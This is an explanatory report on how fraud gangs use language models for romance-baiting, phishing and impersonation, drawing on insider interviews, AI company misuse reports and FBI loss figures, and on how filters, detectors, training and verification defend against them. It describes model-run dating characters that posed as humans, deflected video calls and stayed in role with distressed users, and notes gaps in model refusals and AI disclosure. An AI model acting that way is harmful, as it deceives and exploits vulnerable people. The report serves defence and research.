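Fraud gangs in Southeast Asia routinely use language models, mainly to translate and draft messages that a person then sends. Investigators have documented far fewer cases in which a model held the conversation itself, or in which someone used a model to research a named target. Few of those cases have a confirmed number of victims.

### Interviews with people from the compounds

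The most detailed account of daily practice comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, most as trafficking victims. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe and well enough to take part. They also interviewed five victims from a Chinese peer-support group.

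The researchers took notes instead of making recordings to protect the interviewees. Two researchers coded the same set of interviews separately and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82). This shows that they read the notes the same way, but the accounts may not be typical, because people who escaped and reached a charity may have worked in different places from those who never got out.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and in all 34 interviews from this period the insider reported daily use of ChatGPT. Thirty said that workers reached it through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because of fears of government surveillance. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT was commonly used in the compounds these people knew. It doesn't show how common the practice is among fraudsters in general, because the researchers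 did not choose interviewees at random, and several people from one compound would all describe the same practice.

The paper's best-known figure, given in its abstract, is that 87% of "scam labor" consists of conversational tasks a model could readily take over. This figure comes from a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The researchers worked out the division's structure from floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that personnel officers had confirmed. The 87% therefore describes the work of roughly 260 people in one organisation. Other compounds may divide the work differently, and a headcount doesn't measure how well a model would do those jobs.

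### Drafting replies or running the conversation

Gressel and colleagues called a use of AI routine if at least 75% of the 34 insiders described it. Three writing tasks were routine: polishing the tone of a rough draft, translating, and drafting a reply from the victim's chat history. Translation probably extends a gang's reach the most, because it lets staff approach people in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese or Italian without speaking those languages. Short video calls with face-swapping software were also routine.

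In all the writing tasks, a worker still pasted the text into the model and sent the result. In emerging uses, some teams had a model produce many variations of an opening message, and managers handed out collections of instructions that had worked before. In a few trials, one worker used model-written replies to talk to several victims at once. This comes closest to an agent, because a worker handling many chats has little time to read each reply before sending it. But no insider described a system that ran the whole trust-building stage alone.

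In these uses, the personal details came from the victims' answers, and the model helped workers to use them. None involved searching public pages for facts about a target. The interviews are therefore good evidence that gangs use models to personalise conversations, but no evidence that they first use agents to compile profiles.

### Why people still handled the money

When a victim was ready to invest, the low-level worker handed the conversation to a senior specialist. In the main text, Gressel and colleagues say all 145 insiders described this, but their appendix counts systematic handovers in 127 accounts (88%).

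The final stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialist has to improvise, notice when a victim is having doubts and answer objections immediately, while also running the fake investment platform, inventing transactions and moving the money. Automating this stage would save little because few people work on it. As a hypothetical example, say each victim is about to send $50,000. If a model lost one more victim in fifty than a specialist would, the gang would lose an average of $1,000 per victim, probably far more than it saved in wages.

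Cost also slowed the automation of the earlier stages. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model, but Gressel and colleagues give no prices, so it's unclear how large the difference was. A long conversation costs more to automate than a single phishing email because the model has to process some of the history again with every reply. The compounds also recover part of their labour costs from the workers, through charges such as one that an insider described for "breathing seaside air".

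Scammers were still using coerced labour alongside ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely originated in Cambodia and probably operated in or around Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities and to write and translate messages to targets. They also used it for records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts. The network was advertising for more "chatters", with flights and accommodation included, so ChatGPT had evidently not replaced its human chatters.

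Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as models get cheaper and police raids make large compounds riskier to run. One business had already automated most of its conversations by April 2026.

### A dating network that ran mostly on a model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Anthropic's Claude models played the characters behind about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw, although the studio advertised the apps as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

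The characters followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages and deflected requests for photographs or video calls. They stayed in role even when some users told them about a serious illness or acute distress. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. Even these workers mostly replied by tapping one of three suggestions from another model. The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

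This is the clearest case of models holding deceptive conversations on a large scale. It also suggests how a fraudster can avoid the difficult final stage of persuading victims to transfer their savings, since users instead bought coins in the app to keep sending messages. The studio could accept a model's mistakes because each lost customer was worth little. Anthropic gives no figure for users' spending and does not report that the studio researched them beforehand.

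### What other company reports describe

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Operation Date Bait, in which fraudsters in Cambodia aimed social-media advertisements at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts or fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. Staff there took over the conversation, using ChatGPT and some automated software, and a "mentor" pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The gang also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each target with an estimate of how much a final demand could extract. The fraudsters personalised the scam using the advertising category and whatever each man revealed.

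The fraudsters in Operation False Witness approached people who had already lost money to fraud. They posed as lawyers or as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to make fake credentials such as a bar association card. Their targets came through advertisements and social media, so the fraudsters didn't need personal details to know what these people wanted.

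In Operation Silver Lining Playbook, someone who was probably in mainland China asked ChatGPT to write to US state officials and policy analysts on behalf of a fake consulting firm, offering to pay them well for advice. In one case, the user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn page and asked for an email that drew on the person's background. OpenAI could not establish whether anyone sent the emails, and it found no evidence of a reply. The aim was probably to recruit informants rather than to steal money.

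Criminals have also built profiles from stolen data. Anthropic (2025) describes a member of a Russian-language hacking forum who used Claude to analyse files that malware had copied from people's computers, ranking the websites each person visited and inferring their interests. The report doesn't say that anyone used these profiles to write messages. It also describes a Telegram bot that fraudsters could use to write emotionally intelligent replies in romance scams.

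State-backed groups come closer to combining research on people with contacting them. The 2026 Anthropic report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to gather public information, build lists of phishing targets, send the emails and watch for successful break-ins. The group took email from at least eight organisations. It also stole hotel guests' details and used them to identify people of interest, such as Ukrainian officials. Microsoft described this method separately in July 2026. An actor with links to Iran used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, but Anthropic doesn't describe any messages to them.

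| Case | Personal profile | Who held the conversation | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | None reported | Mostly a model | At least 25,000 people chatted, losses unknown |
| Date Bait | Advertising categories only | A chatbot, then mostly people using ChatGPT | Possibly hundreds, unverified |
| Poipet network | None reported | People using ChatGPT | Possibly hundreds of targets, unverified |
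| False Witness | None reported | People using ChatGPT | Some may have lost thousands of dollars, unverified |
| Telegram reply bot | None reported | People using the bot's drafts | No count |
| Silver Lining Playbook | One LinkedIn page | Nobody, as far as is known | No known replies |
| Russian espionage | Public and stolen data, to choose targets | No conversation reported | Email taken from at least eight organisations |

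No agent in these cases researched a named person and then held a conversation with them. The long conversations took place without an outside profile of the target, and no conversation is known in the cases that had a profile.

That is only moderate evidence that the combination is rare. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so it would probably have published one like this if it had found it. But a company sees only what people type into its own models, so it would miss a fraudster who runs a downloaded model, and anything that happens after a message leaves the chat window.

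The reports also give some reason to doubt that these frauds succeed because of the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the people OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. In its 2026 report, OpenAI judged that targeted advertising was a key driver of engagement in Date Bait, and that how a scam reaches people matters a great deal, however much AI it uses.

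### What the official losses count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in reported losses, 26% more than in 2024. The averages below are losses divided by complaints.

| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
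| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Any type, with the label "AI Related" | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

Phishing and spoofing made up the largest category of complaint but only 1% of losses. That share probably understates the damage, because a stolen password can lead to a loss that is recorded under another category, such as business email compromise. In that fraud, someone poses as a business contact to redirect a payment. The FBI probably also counts much of the money lost to romance-baiting as investment fraud rather than romance fraud. It attributes 7.2 billion dollars to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and its description of how these scams unfold closely matches romance-baiting.

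The AI label applies across crime types, so its $893 million in losses is already counted in the other categories. Labelled complaints make up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often fraudsters use a model, because victims usually can't tell. Even deliberate testing may not settle the question. *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) describes how the developer Álvaro Martínez Majado tested several accounts that asked where he lived, what he liked and what he did for work. One of them followed an instruction he had written in code, which a simple script would be unlikely to do, but he still could not establish whether a model, a person or a mix of the two was replying.

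The interviews with 34 insiders suggest that the AI label misses most cases. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams. If ChatGPT is as routine there as the insiders reported, a model probably played some part in most of the $7.2 billion lost to these scams. That total is about eight times the losses labelled as involving AI across all crimes.

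SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, therefore calls the 893 million dollars "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a statement about how much money fraudsters took while using AI, although some victims may wrongly suspect AI. But AI didn't necessarily cause that much loss, since a worker who used ChatGPT to correct a message might have got the money anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* describes the same sum as losses to "AI-enabled fraud", which could lead readers to assume that the fraud depended on AI. The 26% rise in total losses doesn't show how much loss AI caused either, since more fraud, larger thefts or more reporting could each produce it.

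Fraud statistics have no category for personalised messages. A complaint about a generic parcel notice and one about a message that named the victim's choir would both count as phishing. Verizon separates phishing from pretexting, but not tailored messages from generic ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* comes closest to measuring how common personalisation is. It found several personal details in 8.6% of its real fraudulent emails. The researchers had selected all of these emails as spear phishing, so the share among all phishing emails is probably lower.

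### Where other headline numbers come from

Some figures in the company reports are easy to mistake for counts of victims. OpenAI says the Date Bait scheme was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its main evidence was what the fraudsters typed into ChatGPT, which suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. Many targets never pay, and workers with quotas have a reason to exaggerate to their supervisors. The Telegram bot in the 2025 Anthropic report had more than 10,000 monthly users, but these were people who wanted help writing messages, not victims.

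Claims about how well phishing works can also rest on little data. The 54% rate for automated emails, for example, is based on 14 clicks. Other claims come from security vendors. Barracuda Networks, the source of the claim that spear phishing accounts for 66% of breaches, sells email security, and Keepnet, which supplied some of Verizon's data on voice and text messages, sells simulated attacks. The vendors' numbers may be accurate for their own customers, but those customers aren't a random sample of organisations. Simulations also measure how employees respond to a test, not how often criminals try the same thing.

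## What protects people from messages that know them?

In one test, a university's mail filter flagged 1 of 3,949 phishing emails. In a large randomised trial, employees who received phishing training clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who didn't. These results make it doubtful that filters or people will reliably recognise a well-personalised message. Measures that work even when nobody notices the deception seem more promising, such as phoning the supposed sender on a known number or using a sign-in method that fails on fake sites. Researchers have tested these measures less often, so the case for them rests mostly on how they work.

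### Limiting what strangers can find

The earliest defence is to make less personal information public. In Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues could send only generic emails to employees whose email addresses led to no public information. If an organisation stopped publishing email addresses next to names and job descriptions, more of its staff would be in that position.

Keeping personal details from attackers would probably reduce clicks moderately. Generic emails drew more than half as many clicks as personalised ones from comparable employees, so an attacker who found no personal details and sent a generic email instead would lose less than half the clicks.

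Removing only some of the details may achieve even less. Czybik and colleagues conclude that extensive public information is not necessarily a vulnerability in itself, because the employees with the longest profiles clicked least. An attacker needs only one or two good details for an email, so a professor who halves a long staff page has probably left enough. The most useful details to remove may be connections, such as who works with whom or who approves payments, since these show an attacker whom to imitate.

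Many institutions can't hide their staff, because students need to find their lecturers and the public has a right to know who runs a public office. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend cutting unnecessary personal details instead of removing names, roles and addresses altogether. A choir could publish a shared address for its treasurer without naming the treasurer. This works less well for organisations that build addresses from staff names, because anyone who knows the name can often guess the address. It also doesn't protect against leaked records or the use of details people tell a stranger themselves.

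### What model providers can do

The company behind a model can act before a message is written. It can train the model to refuse, watch accounts for signs of fraud, and make the model disclose that it is an AI.

Refusal is difficult for models because, as Heiding and colleagues point out, a good phishing email and a legitimate one may differ only in the sender's intentions. A model that refused to write friendly invitations to named researchers would be useless to conference organisers. The Heiding and Gressel teams tested commercial models and found gaps in their refusals and in their disclosure that they are AI.

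Account monitoring can detect misuse that a single request doesn't reveal, such as thousands of requests for warm replies to lonely men from one account that plays dozens of characters. The dating-app studio and the Cambodian fraud networks came to light in reports by companies whose models they had used, but by then the studio's characters had talked to at least 25,000 people. Monitoring also can't detect a fraudster who runs a downloaded model.

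Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot would help most in a long false friendship, which depends on the target believing that the friend is a person. It would make no difference when a worker pastes a model's draft into a chat. It also would not stop people from giving away personal facts. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, most participants did so when a chatbot asked, although they knew it was a chatbot.

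Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could test a suspicious conversation partner with counting or spatial puzzles that people solve better than models. The test gets weaker as models improve, and a human fraudster would pass it. People will also think to use it only once they are suspicious, and becoming suspicious is the hardest part.

### Why filters miss harmless-looking messages

In a test separate from their main experiment, Czybik and colleagues sent their emails through the spam filter and commercial threat-management system at the university in Braunschweig. The two systems flagged only one email. The test covered one institution's equipment, and another product might do better, but it would face the same problem. Filters can recognise the repeated wording of mass phishing, whereas each of these emails had its own text and resembled the invitations that academics receive every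 week.

Filters do better once someone has noticed a campaign. Czybik and colleagues reused a small set of invented senders and acknowledge that blocking those names would have stopped the emails. But an attacker can change names, and a rule written afterwards doesn't protect the first recipients.

Conversations are even harder to screen. Gressel and colleagues tested three tools that developers use to screen chatbot output: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons they couldn't send victims' real conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each kind. Three experts on romance-baiting checked 40% of the romance-baiting dialogues. The tools processed one message at a time, and the researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if any message in it was flagged.

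| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues report that the tools detected none of the romance-baiting. Their table shows some flags, but when they inspected the flagged messages, they found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's tool, for example, had classed a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The dialogues ran for seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, so even a tool that wrongly flagged only one message in 1,300 would flag nearly a fifth of the dialogues.

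A tax scam contains threats and demands that look criminal on their own. In the early weeks of romance-baiting, each message is one a kind friend might send, and the harm comes from what the conversation leads to. A tool that checks each message separately can't connect a harmless question about sleep with a harmless remark about a good year for investments. The OpenAI and Google tools were also poorly suited to the task, since they mainly detect abusive language and missed even the obvious tax scams. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it caught blatant fraud but still missed the friendly messages used in romance-baiting.

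The test dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, so a detector would have had to predict fraud from what might equally have been the start of a real friendship. Reading each message more carefully would not solve that problem.

### Detectors that judge intent

A language model can read an email and judge what the sender wants, which a list of suspicious words can't do. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o and asked how likely each email was to be suspicious. They counted an email as flagged if the answer was above 50%.

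| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| Model-written, sent in the experiment | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Model-written, for fictional people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Everyday phishing from online collections | 53 | 81% | 69% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. The ten it missed were all everyday phishing. GPT-4o missed most of the model-written emails, so a filter's accuracy depends on which language model it uses. Both models date from 2024, and the large gap between them is a reason to test any current model before relying on it.

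The lack of false alarms is weak evidence because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. Even though none were wrongly flagged, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their collection was too unbalanced to support general claims about filtering.

False alarms matter so much because most email is legitimate. Suppose an organisation receives 100,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. A detector that catches 97% of the phishing and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 97 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Employees would soon ignore alarms that were wrong ten times in eleven. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, roughly as many as the correct ones.

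The test was also easier than a real inbox. The same set of instructions had produced all the model-written emails, so they may have shared a recognisable style. Claude could also see the sender's address, which it often gave as its reason for suspicion. A message from a colleague's hijacked account would not provide that clue. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) supports this concern. It tested two newer models on a collection of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 synthetic variants. The models detected phishing well without being given examples, but their performance depended on whether they received information about the email as well as its text. They also had trouble telling spam from valid mail.

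*PiMRef* (2025), which introduces a spear-phishing detector, points out that older detectors trained on outdated emails both miss phishing and flag legitimate messages, because phishing has changed since those emails were collected.

Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to screening emails with language models. Heiding and colleagues put the price at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, and estimate that most models would prevent more loss than they cost to run.

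### Detectors that read the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues propose software that monitors a conversation over time for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money, but they have not tested it. The software would also need access to both stages of the conversation, and fraudsters often move the target to another app long before they mention money.

Kumarage and colleagues tested a detector, SE-OmniGuard, on complete conversations with their simulated recruiters, journalists and funders. Several small models each examine one aspect of a conversation, such as the tactics in use or the sensitive facts disclosed, and a larger model combines their findings into a verdict. SE-OmniGuard classified 81.3% of conversations correctly, compared with 66.8% for a GPT-4o model that had seen one malicious and one harmless example.

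Kumarage and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate in their main results, but their published scores imply one if half the test conversations were malicious, as the scores suggest. SE-OmniGuard caught about 82% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless conversations, while the GPT-4o model caught about 38% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Much of SE-OmniGuard's advantage therefore came from flagging conversations more readily.

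By the same calculation, SE-OmniGuard also erred unevenly, flagging about 5% of the harmless conversations with journalists and about 42% of those with funders. A choir treasurer who used it would get a warning about two in five honest funders. That error rate might be tolerable if the software only suggested checking who the funder was, but it would be far too high if the software blocked the conversation.

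The test does support checking conversations for trust-building as well as for disclosures of sensitive information. The other detectors relied heavily on such disclosures, so they did worst on conversations in which the attacker had only gained the victim's trust. SE-OmniGuard did better on these.

However, the researchers told the system the simulated victim's personality, which a real system would not have been told. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that a future version could infer personality from a person's behaviour. That version would have to build a psychological profile of everyone it protected, and anyone who stole the profiles would learn a lot about how to approach those people.

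### Warnings and reports from colleagues

A filter can deliver a message with a warning when the signs of phishing are too weak to justify blocking it. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this with 14,733 employees of a large company, each of whom received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Employees who saw no warnings clicked on about 10.1% of the emails sent to them. A short warning reduced this to 3.6%, and a longer one that listed the reasons for suspicion reduced it to 3.3%. The difference between the two warnings was not significant.

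A fall of about two-thirds is large, and the random assignment makes it good evidence. But the company put these warnings only on its simulated emails, so employees may have learned that a warning always meant phishing. They might take warnings less seriously if legitimate emails carried them too. More fundamentally, something has to trigger the warning, and the filters in Braunschweig would almost never have done so for personalised messages.

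Employees can catch phishing emails that the filter misses. Lain and colleagues added a button for reporting emails, and people kept using it throughout the 15-month study. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it, probably including one within 5 minutes. Only 68% of reports were correct, but an automatic second check handled most of the mistakes, leaving the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to examine by hand. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more.

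Personalisation also weakens employee reporting as a defence. An employee's report protects colleagues only if the IT department can find similar emails in their inboxes, which is harder when the attacker writes a new email for each person, though the link or the sender's domain may still match. People may also report less, as they did in the survey by Francia and colleagues when messages contained more personal detail.

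### Does training cover personalised messages?

Phishing training usually involves sending employees simulated phishing emails and showing a page of advice to anyone who clicks. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned half their participants to receive this page and found that it made people more likely to click. The trained half clicked on about 6.1% of their emails, compared with about 5.2% for the untrained half. Reading the page was voluntary, and some people may have misunderstood it. Of the survey respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails.

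A later trial found that training helped slightly. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group, through eight months of simulated phishing. They randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of training or to none. Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more. A false notice about the vacation policy fooled 30.8% of recipients, while one about an Outlook password fooled 1.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

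More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who started one without finishing. The finishers may have been more careful people to begin with, but Ho and colleagues point out that finishing a page of plain text brought no such benefit, which counts against that explanation. The hospital group's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it almost a year earlier.

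Other studies are more encouraging. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations and found that regular simulations and training halved the rate of successful attacks within six months. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) found that employees clicked less in later phases of a long programme. But clicks can fall because the later emails are easier to recognise. Ho and colleagues argue that only an untrained group receiving the same emails can rule this out. Trials with such groups have found small benefits, no benefit, or harm.

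Some of the benefit of training may come from the reminder rather than the lesson. In a follow-up by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training slightly reduced later clicks. But according to Ho and colleagues, it worked no better than an email that only warned people about the consequences of failing another test, and such an email costs much less than a course.

None of this establishes whether training protects people from messages written for them. Lain and colleagues say that their emails imitated broad campaigns, not individually crafted spear phishing. Ho and colleagues used ten fixed emails. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* examined how personalisation affected people's responses, but the halving it reports is for all the simulated attacks combined. The Braunschweig experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how many more employees would have clicked without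 the briefing and training material.

Training could backfire if it teaches people to look for clumsy spelling and impersonal greetings, since a personalised email has neither. Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalised examples to training, which is sensible but untested. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to training with such examples, training without them, or no training, and later sending everyone both personalised and generic emails.

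### Checking the claim and slowing the payment

Strangers can know a great deal about a person, so a personal detail in a message doesn't prove who sent it. The recipient can check what the detail implies. For example, an email that mentions a shared project implies that the sender works on it, and the recipient can call the colleague who runs the project to find out whether that is true. When Heiding and colleagues asked language models how to respond to suspicious emails, the models similarly advised verifying the request through a second channel.

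The second channel has to be one the recipient already knew, such as the telephone number on a bank card or an old invoice. A number in the message leads back to the fraudster. So does a reply to the email if the fraudster has taken over the sender's account, as SEABORGIUM did with its victims' accounts. An incoming call is also weak evidence of who is calling, because software can imitate a voice, so the recipient should hang up and dial the known number.

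This check doesn't get weaker as the message gets more convincing, because a fraudster who knows everything about the choir still can't answer the telephone at its bank. But people have to remember to call. In the telephone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, a third of the people who had heard an explicit warning still gave the secret away. An organisation can rely less on memory by blocking payments to new bank details until a second employee has confirmed them by telephone.

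Such calls cost little compared with the losses they could prevent. An office that receives 20 requests a month to change a supplier's bank details, and takes three minutes to check each one, would spend an hour a month on them, or about 600 dollars a year at 50 dollars an hour. The average loss from business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 was about 123,000 dollars, so the calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every 200 years.

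Delaying a payment gives other people time to notice the fraud. If a third of co-workers' reports arrive within half an hour, as Lain and colleagues found, a payment held until the afternoon may still be unsent when the first report comes in. Waiting also defeats false deadlines like Daniel's, because a genuine funder can usually extend an offer by a day. It helps less against a fraudster who has spent weeks gaining someone's trust, since the victim will still want to pay the next day. In that case the second person matters more than the delay, provided the fraudster hasn't been talking to them as well.

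### Limiting the damage after a mistake

Some people will click malicious links no matter what their organisation does, so Czybik and colleagues consider technical limits on the damage the most reliable protection. They did not measure how well these limits work, but the mechanisms are well understood.

Multi-factor sign-in requires something besides a password, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. The common version uses a code sent to a phone, but a person who believes a fake page is real will type the code there too, and the fraudster can use it immediately on the real site. Passkeys and security keys prevent this. The user's device holds a secret key that it will use only with the web address where the user registered it. A fake site has a different address, so the sign-in fails even if the user is convinced the site is real.

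A passkey protects only the sign-in. It doesn't stop people from sending money, installing a harmful app or reading out a customer's details over the phone. It also protects much less if the service lets callers reset an account by giving a few personal facts, since a profile contains those facts.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its owner needs for work. If a choir's treasurer can see the accounts but needs a second signature to move more than 200 pounds, a fraudster who takes over the treasurer's account has the same limit. Czybik and colleagues also recommend opening risky files in isolation and dividing a network into separate parts, so that one infected computer doesn't expose the rest. These measures are inconvenient, and staff who have to wait for permission too often tend to find ways around them.

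As a last defence, banks can hold an unusual transfer while they question the customer. This is one of the few measures that can still help a romance-baiting victim, who wants to make the payment and has passed every security check. Even without knowing about the friendship, the bank can see that someone who has never bought cryptocurrency is about to send most of their savings to a new account. Like email filters, these holds cause false alarms, because people also make large, unusual payments when they buy a house. Fraudsters can also prepare victims for the bank's questions, so a hold works best when the bank asks who suggested the investment and whether the customer has ever met them, and gives the customer time to talk to someone else before answering.
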